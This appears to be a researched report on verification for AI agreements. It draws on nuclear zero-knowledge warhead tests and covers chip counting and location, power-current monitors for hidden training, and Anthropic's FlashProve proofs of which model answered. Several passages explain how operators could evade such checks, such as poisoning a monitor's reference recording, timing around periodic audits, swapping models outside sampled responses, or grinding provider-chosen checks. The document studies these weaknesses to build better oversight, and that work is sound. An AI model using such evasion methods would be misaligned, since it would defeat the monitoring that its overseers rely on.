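The inspector sees only the totals. For a genuine warhead, each total is about 1,000, as the inspector already knew, so the totals reveal nothing about the design. Counts vary randomly, typically by about 32 (the square root of 1,000). The fake's extra 250 at detector B is almost eight times that, far too much to be chance.

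A dishonest host could load detector B with 100 instead of 350, so that the fake also comes out at 1,000. To guard against this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors before the inspector chooses which set goes behind the inspected item and which goes behind a trusted reference warhead. If the inspector reverses the pairing the host planned, detector B ends at 1,250 behind the fake and at 750 behind the reference warhead. The host has an even chance of escaping detection in each round, so the chance of escaping five rounds in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

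*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) tested the method on blocks of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. The seven detectors were filled with tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there were no electronics for either side to tamper with. The expected total was 1,191 bubbles per detector. The genuine arrangement gave results consistent with random noise, and three of the four fakes were very clearly detected. The fourth fake, in which an aluminium cube replaced a single steel one, gave a less decisive result, since a genuine object would look that unusual about 1.3% of the time. The paper suggests repeated testing for differences that small. The experiment used no nuclear material and viewed the blocks from only one angle.

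Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia reviewed the idea in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* and found several weaknesses. A match shows only that the objects are alike, so unless someone has independently confirmed that the reference object is a warhead, all the objects could be empty containers. Mistakes can also reveal secrets. If the neutron beam fails to switch on, the detectors in the example read 700, 350 and 550, and the inspector can subtract those from 1,000 to recover the image of the warhead. Inspectors would also want to see the equipment reject a fake to confirm that it works, but a rejection can reveal part of what the host loaded.

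Sandia's own design avoids loading anything secret. Two objects stand on opposite sides of a single detector, and a mask rotates around the detector. One half of the mask is the inverse of the other, so whenever it blocks radiation from one object, it lets through the matching radiation from the other. If the objects are identical, the detector's count stays constant as the mask turns. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports twenty laboratory trials of one version, in which the false items set off alarms about as often as the team's models predicted.

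In August 2025 the team took two devices to Pantex, a US nuclear weapons plant in Texas, and used them to measure two assemblies built like nuclear weapons but without the explosives and electrical parts. Marleau (2025) writes in the final report on the COGNIZANT project that the data showed both a successful match and a successful mismatch, but warns that saved data from many repeated measurements could reveal sensitive details. The first zero-knowledge proposal had been made thirteen years earlier, and no treaty yet used the method.

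### Who set the task and who judged the result

The zero-knowledge idea came from a university, which suggests that weapons laboratories don't have to invent the instruments themselves. But they have knowledge that outsiders lack about what a real warhead emits, which details would help someone copy it, and how a clever host might cheat. They also have access to plutonium and realistic test objects, while Philippe and colleagues had to use metal cubes.

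Governments directed the laboratories and paid for most of this work. The State Department funded Sandia's first prototype, and the US Department of Energy and two private foundations funded the Princeton experiment. A Honeywell subsidiary manages Sandia under contract to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for nuclear weapons. ARPA and the Atomic Energy Commission sponsored Vela, and both superpowers asked for the joint experiment.

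Political leaders decided whether to use the results. By 2002 the Trilateral Initiative's working group had found no technical problem that would prevent inspections, and the legal agreement was almost ready. But new administrations had taken over in Washington and Moscow, and neither supported the effort as its predecessor had. Shea wrote in a later conference abstract that they decided to end it, call it a success and walk away. This is good evidence for sceptics who doubt that a lack of verification is what holds agreements back. The tools did survive as an option, however, and Shea and Rockwood write in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the draft agreement could still serve as a basis for new ones.

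### How far the analogy extends to AI

Most of the leading AI developers are private companies, and no government has given them the job of verifying one another. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. In the nuclear cases, governments approached the laboratories. This difference matters because a government can order a laboratory it owns to finish an unwelcome project, while a company can usually drop a project that starts to hurt its business.

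Public ownership did not remove the conflict of interest, as the muffling dispute shows. A private developer would face similar temptations as well as commercial ones. The United States and the Soviet Union also each had weapons laboratories that could examine the other side's instruments, a protection that an AI regulator may lack. A rival AI company could probably examine a competitor's tool, but a regulator with a handful of engineers would struggle to.

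Nuclear weapons also leave much more physical evidence than AI systems do. Nuclear explosions shake the ground, and plutonium is rare and radioactive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear checks rest on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, and that nothing comparable exists for detecting whether an AI system will cause harm. Baker proposes checking the hardware instead, since the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips. Those checks could show how much computing someone did, and perhaps what kind, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous.

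The strongest verification system for each of the three main kinds of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, although few countries have tried to cheat under these systems. Baker is cautiously optimistic that AI verification could become about as manageable. Engineers would first need to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and governments would need to set up a limited system that they could strengthen later. Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, so a developer with a stake in future rules helped pay for it, though the conclusions are Baker's own.

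The case for starting with a limited system comes from the history of the IAEA. Its inspectors at first covered only research reactors, and later all the nuclear sites that a country declared. Iraq still nearly built a bomb, using buildings next to the ones they were visiting, and this was discovered only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Many governments then gave the inspectors wider powers to look for secret sites. Weapons programmes were slow enough that all the ones these early inspections missed were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. An AI agreement might not survive a gap in verification that took years to close, since developers can release several new models in that time.

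Fast progress also makes the rules go out of date. The isotopes that make plutonium suitable for weapons have not changed since 1963, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given ability. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore separate the question of whether a developer stayed under a limit from the question of whether the limit reduces the danger. They also note that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or seriously tested.

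AI verifiers can probably learn the most from the warhead problem. A developer may want to prove something about a model without handing over its weights, much as a host wants to prove something about a warhead without revealing its design. Comparing computer files avoids some of the physical difficulties, such as misaligned detectors and random neutron counts, because two copies either match exactly or don't. The Sandia group notes that zero-knowledge proofs can in principle confirm any computation, though they require a lot of computing. However, a developer can copy a model after an inspection and change the copy, whereas a warhead under seal stays where it is.

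*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. The researchers draw on past cooperation between countries, discuss verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure, and find that the available mechanisms vary in maturity. The 1988 nuclear experiment is a useful model for building that trust, because its two explosions let each side try its instruments on the other's territory before relying on them. An equivalent for AI might start with a small training run that neither country minds exposing, on chips that both have been allowed to examine.

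## Checking where AI chips are and what they compute

A joint test on one small cluster would not show what the rest of each country's chips were doing. A verifier also has to count the chips that exist, locate them, check what they are running, and limit what anyone could do with undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the problem similarly. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI work.) Their principle is that if anyone has enough chips to break an agreement, those chips must be monitored. They compare eight proposals for international agreements and find that the proposals focus mostly on chips the verifier already knows about, and less on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

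### Counting the chips

New chips are fairly easy to count because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Inspectors at these companies' sites could record each chip and track it to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough to control new chips today, since governments could stop production if tracking failed. They consider only technical feasibility, not whether the companies and their governments would agree to it.

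Chips already sold are harder to locate. The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, and the data centres Epoch has identified house only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million, though Epoch was looking only for large sites.

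### Locating a chip by signal delay

One way to locate a chip is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. The signal has to go out and back, so a chip that replies within t milliseconds is at most 150t km from the server.

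Suppose a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and receives a reply 4 milliseconds later. The chip must be within 600 km, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. A reply from mainland China, more than 2,000 km away, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be there. The chip is probably much closer than 600 km, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight.

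An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. A slow reply therefore proves very little, since a chip that replies after 20 milliseconds could be 3,000 km away or nearby on a congested network. Timing replies to servers in several places narrows down the location, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

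An unexplained delay of only 0.2 milliseconds adds 30 km to the bound. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The method can't show who is using a chip, so it would miss a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet. It also depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who copied the key could answer from somewhere else.

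### NVIDIA's tracking tool and the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, introduced a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. It uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). By May 2026 the tool was free and generally available, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On 30 November the company said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Customers audited by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips.

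NVIDIA said the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5 per cent of the chips in Epoch's count, which also includes other makers' chips. Voltgrid News points out that the company gave no start date and did not say which chips the rule covers or what happens to operators that refuse. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

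The announcement came a day before Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, was due to face questions in Congress about reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the announcement marked a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls.

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks for advanced chips sent abroad. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a member of Congress who cosponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite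 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to *MIT Technology Review*'s questions about it.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose the verification method, such as signal timing or site audits, and gives it up to a year after the bill becomes law to require one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the bill for asking only for "periodic" audits. Unless audits are random or come at very short notice, an owner can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors have long faced the same problem.

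On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this was the last approval they needed to join the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Act was not yet law at that point. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at up to 65% (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

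The act and NVIDIA's rule both serve American export controls, which are meant to keep advanced chips away from China. An agreement to slow AI development would also need a register of chips, and some of the same technology could be used to create it. But China has little reason to trust a register that the United States set up to enforce export controls, so the two countries would probably have to build a new one together.

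### Checking what a chip has run

A verifier who knows where the chips are still has to find out what they are computing. Baker and colleagues divide this into checking that the declared work was what the operator claimed and checking that the data centre did no other work.

The verifier can do the first task by rerunning only a sample of the training run. The operator divides the run into segments and saves a copy of the model at the start and end of each. It publishes a cryptographic commitment to every copy, a short value that makes any later change to the copy detectable without revealing its contents. The verifier picks some segments at random, and a cluster of chips that both sides trust reruns them with the declared code and data. If a rerun does not produce the copy saved at the end of that segment, something in the declaration was false.

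If 1% of the segments are false, a random check of 100 segments has a 63% chance of including at least one false segment (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a check of 300 has a 95% chance. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of finding it. Random checks are therefore likely to catch a large secret project but unlikely to catch a small change, such as a little forbidden data in one segment.

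Reruns also don't always match exactly, because chips can round numbers slightly differently. The verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can try to stay within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns as an open problem. Verifiers can also check inference by rerunning a sample of the model's answers, and cryptographic proofs could eventually make some of those reruns unnecessary.

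Reruns do not reveal work that the operator left out of the declaration. To detect it, the verifier needs to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in 30 days. If the declared jobs should have taken 600,000, the operator has to account for the other 120,000. The operator might say that the chips were idle or that the jobs ran inefficiently, so the verifier needs evidence about how busy the chips were.

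Chips themselves could provide evidence of what they compute. With on-chip attestation, a chip signs a report of the software it has loaded, and future versions could also keep a log of its work for confidential analysis. This gives more detail than any other method, but both sides have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. An inspector from China or the United States would have good reason to doubt a report signed by the other country's chip.

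Devices outside the chips avoid some of this difficulty. Large training runs split the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a network tap can copy the traffic for comparison with what the declared job should produce. Sensors can measure physical signals such as power use, which show roughly how hard the chips are working. Both sides could inspect these devices before installation, and engineers could add some versions to existing data centres.

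### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues arrange these methods, together with evidence from people, into six layers. They designed the scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their activity for confidential analysis | Most detailed evidence | Requires trust in the chip's supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
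| Network taps | Devices compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Sensors and reruns | Sensors estimate total work, and a trusted cluster reruns samples | Can work with existing chips | Needs a separate trusted cluster and solutions to open technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
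| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence from people, computers and communications | A country may be able to do it alone | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Each layer, if states built it fully, could verify compliance without the others. Several layers are much more reliable than one, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three layers misses one violation in five. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same violation only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three rely on the same company's chips and somebody has tampered with those chips, they may fail together, and the chance of a miss stays close to 20%. This is a good reason to combine methods as different as power meters and interviews, since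 a flaw in a chip will not stop an engineer from reporting a secret project.

Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and outlined a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start with relatively little preparation.

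### Detecting secret training from electric current

An experiment in Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, produced encouraging results for the sensor layer. It tested whether the current a GPU draws reveals training when the rules permit only inference and idle time. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current during training, inference and idle time, using a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that fits around a cable and measures the current without touching the conductor.

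Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the permitted work alone, so that it would flag anything that looked different. This matters because a verifier can't collect examples of every trick an operator might try. The test included five ways of disguising training, and the model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows (short stretches) of prohibited training, including the disguised ones.

Kimpson also ran the model as a continuous monitor while training alternated with declared inference on the same hardware. The monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work. The true miss rate for episodes like these could still be as high as about 1.6% (at 95% confidence), and the result is weaker evidence about untested disguises.

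The monitor's main weakness is its reference recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time. That failure would be a nuisance, but an obvious one. It is more dangerous if the operator secretly trains a model while making the recording. The monitor can then treat training as normal and miss it later, while raising no alarm on the declared work, so the verifier would have no sign that it had failed. An outsider can measure the current without the operator's help, but still has to make sure that the recording contains only permitted work.

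### From a test to a data centre

False alarms would be the first difficulty in a real data centre. One alarm per 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single GPU, but at that rate 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 an hour. The estimate is based on a single alarm, so the true rate could be quite different.

The verifier could look for alarms that occur together. If false alarms on different GPUs are independent, about three of the 10,000 GPUs would start a false alarm in any ten-second period. A secret training job on 1,000 GPUs would probably set off hundreds of alarms in the same time. But ordinary events, such as a company updating the model it offers to customers, can also affect many chips at once. Somebody would need to test whether the monitor can distinguish these events from violations.

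A verifier would also have to confirm that the operator ran only permitted work while making the reference recordings. Random reruns of that work would provide a separate check. The verifier might need new recordings for each type of chip and each major change of model or software. If a data centre also runs permitted jobs unrelated to AI, such as weather simulations, the recordings would have to include those too.

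Fitting every GPU with its own coil gives a clear signal but requires installing and protecting thousands of them. A sensor on a cable that supplies many GPUs would be cheaper, but the GPUs' signals would blend together, and it is unclear how well this would work. Baker and colleagues say engineers still have to develop suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and better ways to predict how much power a declared job should use.

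### Whether to verify inference first or training as well

The rule in Kimpson's experiment suits a complete halt to training, under which companies could keep offering their existing models. An agreement to slow down would allow limited training. There is a dispute about whether verification should start with inference alone or also cover limited training.

Inference is easier to check than training. The model stays the same, so the operator can commit to its weights once, and the verifier can rerun individual answers quickly. Checks on training also involve data and code that companies are especially keen to protect. A rule that forbids all training leaves less room for dispute than one that allows some, because any training is a violation. It also costs companies less than switching the chips off, because they can still serve their customers.

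The political objection to a halt is that it is much harder to accept than a slowdown. The slower development that Amodei and other leading figures have backed still involves training. Four of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare also allow training runs below a compute ceiling, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest ceiling is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 US order, so it would probably still stop most frontier training.

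A check that only confirms that chips are doing inference also faces a technical objection, because it would leave developers some ways to keep improving their models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the training program strengthens whatever worked. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference. AI agents that do AI research also run on inference.

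Training within limits is harder to verify because permitted and forbidden runs can look the same from outside. A run about to stop at the limit may draw as much power as one that will continue for another month. The verifier has to count the operations and check that a new run does not secretly continue an old one. Commitments to saved copies of the model and random reruns could help with both.

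It makes sense to build the tools for verifying inference first, because even an agreement that allows training has to account for the chips answering users. But if those are the only tools ready when governments negotiate, they will be able to verify only a halt to training, and governments that would have accepted a slowdown might not reach any agreement.

### Chips that nobody declared

All of this monitoring can fail if a country has a large enough data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to become the weakest part of an agreement as better algorithms and hardware let smaller sites do dangerous work. A site with the computing power of 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. They cite a study in which a classifier of satellite images found every data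 centre in its sample above that size and missed all those below it.

The table lists their descriptions and how long a site would need for a large training run, assuming each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Size of hidden site | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | Large water-cooled plant | 3 days | 9.5 months |
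| 1,000 chips | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 chips | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 79 years |

An agreement with a limit of 10²⁶ operations would therefore have a good chance of catching a site that could break the limit within a year, provided nobody tried to hide the site. With a limit of 10²⁴, a site the size of a container could break it. Several small sites could also split a run, although slow connections between them make this harder.

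Records of electricity use have the same problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. A hundred chips draw about as much as a mid-size commercial customer, of which there are millions. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state actively conceals it, though the largest of these would be difficult to hide. They warn that the estimate of data centres above 10 megawatts rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

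Whistleblowers and chip counts can both help here. If a million chips are unaccounted for, a hidden cluster cannot be much larger than that, and this limit falls as investigators trace more of the missing chips.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features built into chips that could restrict their use even after inspectors lose track of them. One proposal is offline licensing, in which a chip stops working when its signed licence runs out. Another is to limit how fast a chip can communicate with other chips, which would make it much less useful for large training runs. These features can do little about older chips that lack them. They also give power to whoever controls the licences, and a government is unlikely to buy chips that a rival can switch off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

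### Who builds these tools

Universities and non-profits do much of the research. Three of the five people who wrote the six-layer study work at RAND, a US research institute, and the others are at the University of Bristol and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. These groups have less reason to prefer weak checks than companies that sell chips or AI models.

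Companies with money at stake build most of the checking tools already in use. NVIDIA earns its revenue from the customers that Fleet Intelligence monitors, and it could lose sales if the tool exposes them. Some smaller firms would gain from such checks. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), citing NBC, reports that GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 to support the Chip Security Act. The firms argued that more reliable checks would speed up export approvals and increase chip sales, and acknowledged that they would benefit because they develop location technology.

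AI developers have played a smaller part in this work on chips, but researchers will probably need their help to test it properly. Kimpson could study a GPU using a coil and a day of recordings, but somebody has to take measurements inside a company that runs 10,000 GPUs to learn how they behave when millions of people start using a new model.

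## Anthropic's FlashProve and proofs of which model answered

AI developers have done more on the narrower problem of proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that does this without revealing the model's weights. It is the clearest example so far of a leading developer building a verification tool that regulators could one day use on developers.

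People who use a model over the internet see only its replies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a routing service, which passes requests on to various models, could secretly substitute a cheaper model, and how an attacker could tamper with the text. Users can't rule out either just because a reply is competent.

### How the proof works

1. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, so it can't swap them later without detection.

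2. The provider answers a customer's request in the usual way and keeps a record.

3. Afterwards, on separate hardware, the provider repeats the calculation and produces a proof that it used the committed weights and followed the model's rules.

4. The customer runs a checking program on the commitment, the request, the reply and the proof. An ordinary processor is enough.

Like the neutron test for warheads, the proof is zero-knowledge. It hides the weights and all intermediate results. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) reports that it doesn't hide the model's architecture (the number and arrangement of its layers). Some companies would want to keep that secret too.

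A model's calculations consist largely of enormous sums, and a customer who checked them by repeating them all would have to run the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains a shortcut called sumcheck, which most proof systems for large models use. Suppose the provider claims that 1, 4, 3 and 7 add up to 15. It reports that the first pair, 1 and 4, adds up to 5 and the second pair, 3 and 7, adds up to 10. The verifier confirms that 5 + 10 = 15. It then puts 5 at position 0 and 10 at position 1, draws a straight line through them, and picks another position at random, say 3, where the line reaches 20. The provider has to extend the individual numbers in the same way. The line through the first number in each pair, 1 and 3, reaches 7 at position 3, and the line through the second numbers, 4 and 7, reaches 13. These add up to 20, which matches the verifier's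 line.

The verifier now has to check only two numbers, 7 and 13, instead of four. A provider who lied about the total would have to report a false line. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false line would almost certainly give the wrong value at a position chosen from billions. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. The verifier can then check the last value against the commitment. Zero-knowledge versions mix in random numbers so that the exchange reveals nothing else. FlashProve replaces the back-and-forth with hash functions (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), so the provider can send the whole proof as one file.

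Producing a proof takes the provider a lot of computation and memory. AI chips are good at multiplying low-precision numbers, but proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result, which can take far more memory than the model itself.

### What a valid proof means

A valid proof shows that the committed weights produce this output from this input. The output may still be false, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) points out, and the model may be unsafe. A company could commit to a dangerous model and correctly prove every answer it gave.

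The commitment is more useful when someone links it to other evidence, such as an independent evaluation. If the evaluator records the commitment of the model it tests, later proofs can show customers that they are getting the same model.

The proof also covers only a single response. A company that proved which model produced each of its answers could still be training another model, as 孙 notes, so a regulator would also need checks, such as power sensors, for undeclared workloads.

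### Results on a 400-billion-parameter model

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model that Meta has released publicly. Many of its layers contain 128 "experts", and each token (a word or part of a word) goes to one of them and to a shared expert that processes every token. Only about 17 billion parameters (weights) are therefore active for any token. FlashProve does the heavy computation only for the active parameters, and it proves that each token went to the right expert without revealing which.

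The figures below come from 孙 and from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The provider used a single H100 chip and 24 processor cores.

| Step | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | Provider, once | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Prove one request of 1,024 tokens | Provider | 58 seconds |
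| Prove 24 such requests together | Provider | 223 seconds, or about 110 tokens a second |
| Download a proof | Customer | 18.78 MB per request |
| Check a proof | Customer | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model and 17.7 hours to check the proof, on different hardware.

Proving still took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same requests with vLLM, a program that many companies use to serve models. At the heaviest load tested, the ratio was about 94. The comparison covers only prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input before it starts to write.

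The prototype has four limits that matter for real services:

- A request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, while people often give commercial models whole documents.
- FlashProve proves the calculation for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, whereas companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently.
- It covers only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Chat services usually add some randomness.
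- In the main test, each proof covered only the first token after the prompt. The team also tried covering every token of the reply, which took no measurable extra time.

The second limit could make an honest company look dishonest. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the two versions can disagree on long texts, or when two tokens have almost the same score. When they disagree, the company can't prove that an answer came from its model, even though it did. For now, FlashProve would suit a provider willing to serve the whole-number version with greedy decoding, which few customers are likely to want.

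The delay also matters because a customer may act on a tampered reply before the proof arrives, and nobody can take back leaked information.

### Proving a random sample

No company will prove every answer, because doing so takes 72 times the ordinary compute, but a company could prove a random sample. As with random reruns of training, 300 proofs would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one swap if 1% of responses came from another model. One H100 could produce those proofs in under an hour.

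If the provider proves 0.1% of its responses, it needs to answer 300,000 requests to supply 300 proofs. This adds 0.001 × 72, or about 7%, to the prefill bill, and about 9% at the highest ratio. Writing the reply takes additional GPU time, so the total bill should rise by a smaller percentage.

A provider that answers a million requests a day would produce 1,000 proofs a day at this rate. Those proofs would have a 95% chance of revealing a swap that affected only 0.3% of responses. A swap aimed at one customer who sends ten requests would be much harder to detect.

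These figures are for proofs that cover the whole reply. If each proof covered one token, and the cheaper model chose the same token as the committed model nine times out of ten, only a tenth of the swaps would fail the check. The chance of catching at least one swap with 300 proofs would fall from 95% to 26%.

Above all, the provider must not know in advance which responses somebody will check. Otherwise it could use the right model for those and a cheaper one for the rest, and every proof would pass. To prevent this, the provider could commit to a log of all its responses before somebody else draws the sample. Customers could then confirm that the log includes the responses they received.

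The sample also has to be drawn from all the traffic. With the current limit on length, a provider could swap models just in long conversations, where nobody can check. A missing proof has to count as a failure, or a cheating provider could say it had lost the record. That rule is fair only if honest providers almost never fail. Song's separate design aims for an honest provider to fail on at most about one response in a million.

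The same design shows why the provider shouldn't choose which parts of a calculation are checked. To save money, Song's system proves only randomly chosen parts of the calculation behind each response. With the default settings, it aims to catch a provider only when at least half of the calculation, measured by the work involved, is wrong, or at least half of the tokens were chosen against the rules. At that threshold, each random check has about an even chance of missing the problem. If a formula uses the provider's data to choose the parts, the provider can keep making trivial changes to that data until the checks miss every error.

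Song allows for up to 2⁶⁴ such attempts. Each has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁵ chance of passing 105 checks, so even 2⁶⁴ attempts would almost certainly all fail. The system runs 105 checks in each of three groups, or 315 in all. If the random choice comes from outside and the target for errors is less strict, 153 checks are enough. Lowering the threshold for bad work from a half to a tenth would require 2,073 checks, and proofs would take about 6.6 times as many resources.

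Song's system works with models as companies run them, with floating-point arithmetic and randomly chosen tokens. In exchange, it gives a weaker guarantee, since a provider could get almost half of the work wrong on every response and still pass.

### Cheaper checks

Several other methods require far less computation from the provider. In TOPLOC, one of the best known, the provider sends its reply with a short fingerprint of the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a text. The verifier runs the same model on the same text and checks that its own activations are close enough to those in the fingerprint. Xia and colleagues note that fingerprints like this give statistical guarantees, whereas a zero-knowledge proof gives cryptographic ones.

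With TOPLOC, the verifier also needs its own copy of the weights. This isn't a problem when the weights are public, but customers of a closed model don't have them. An inspector with a trusted cluster that already holds the weights might well prefer TOPLOC, since they could check many more responses on the same budget. FlashProve is worth the extra expense mainly when the provider can't trust the verifier with the weights, as with a customer, a rival company or a foreign government.

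On-chip attestation is also fast, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Several providers can instead run the same request and settle any disagreement. This works if at least one of them is honest, but all of them need the model, so a company that keeps its weights private can't use this method.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes adding a check to services that already use cryptography to keep customers' prompts private. The check requires only a few extra tokens of computation, but the privacy methods add a lot of overhead, so the check is a small addition mainly for people who would use those methods anyway.

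### Why companies want these proofs

AI companies have commercial reasons to build tools that prove which model answered, whereas governments commissioned most of the nuclear verification tools. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) describes how customers of a routing service could check that they got the model they paid for. A developer could also use proofs to find out whether an intruder had tampered with its servers.

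*AViD Workshop 2026*, an account published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that workshop participants were strongly interested in proving which version of a model is running. It describes such proofs as technically feasible, commercially useful and able to protect developers against insiders. Anthropic had already publicly promised to build a prototype.

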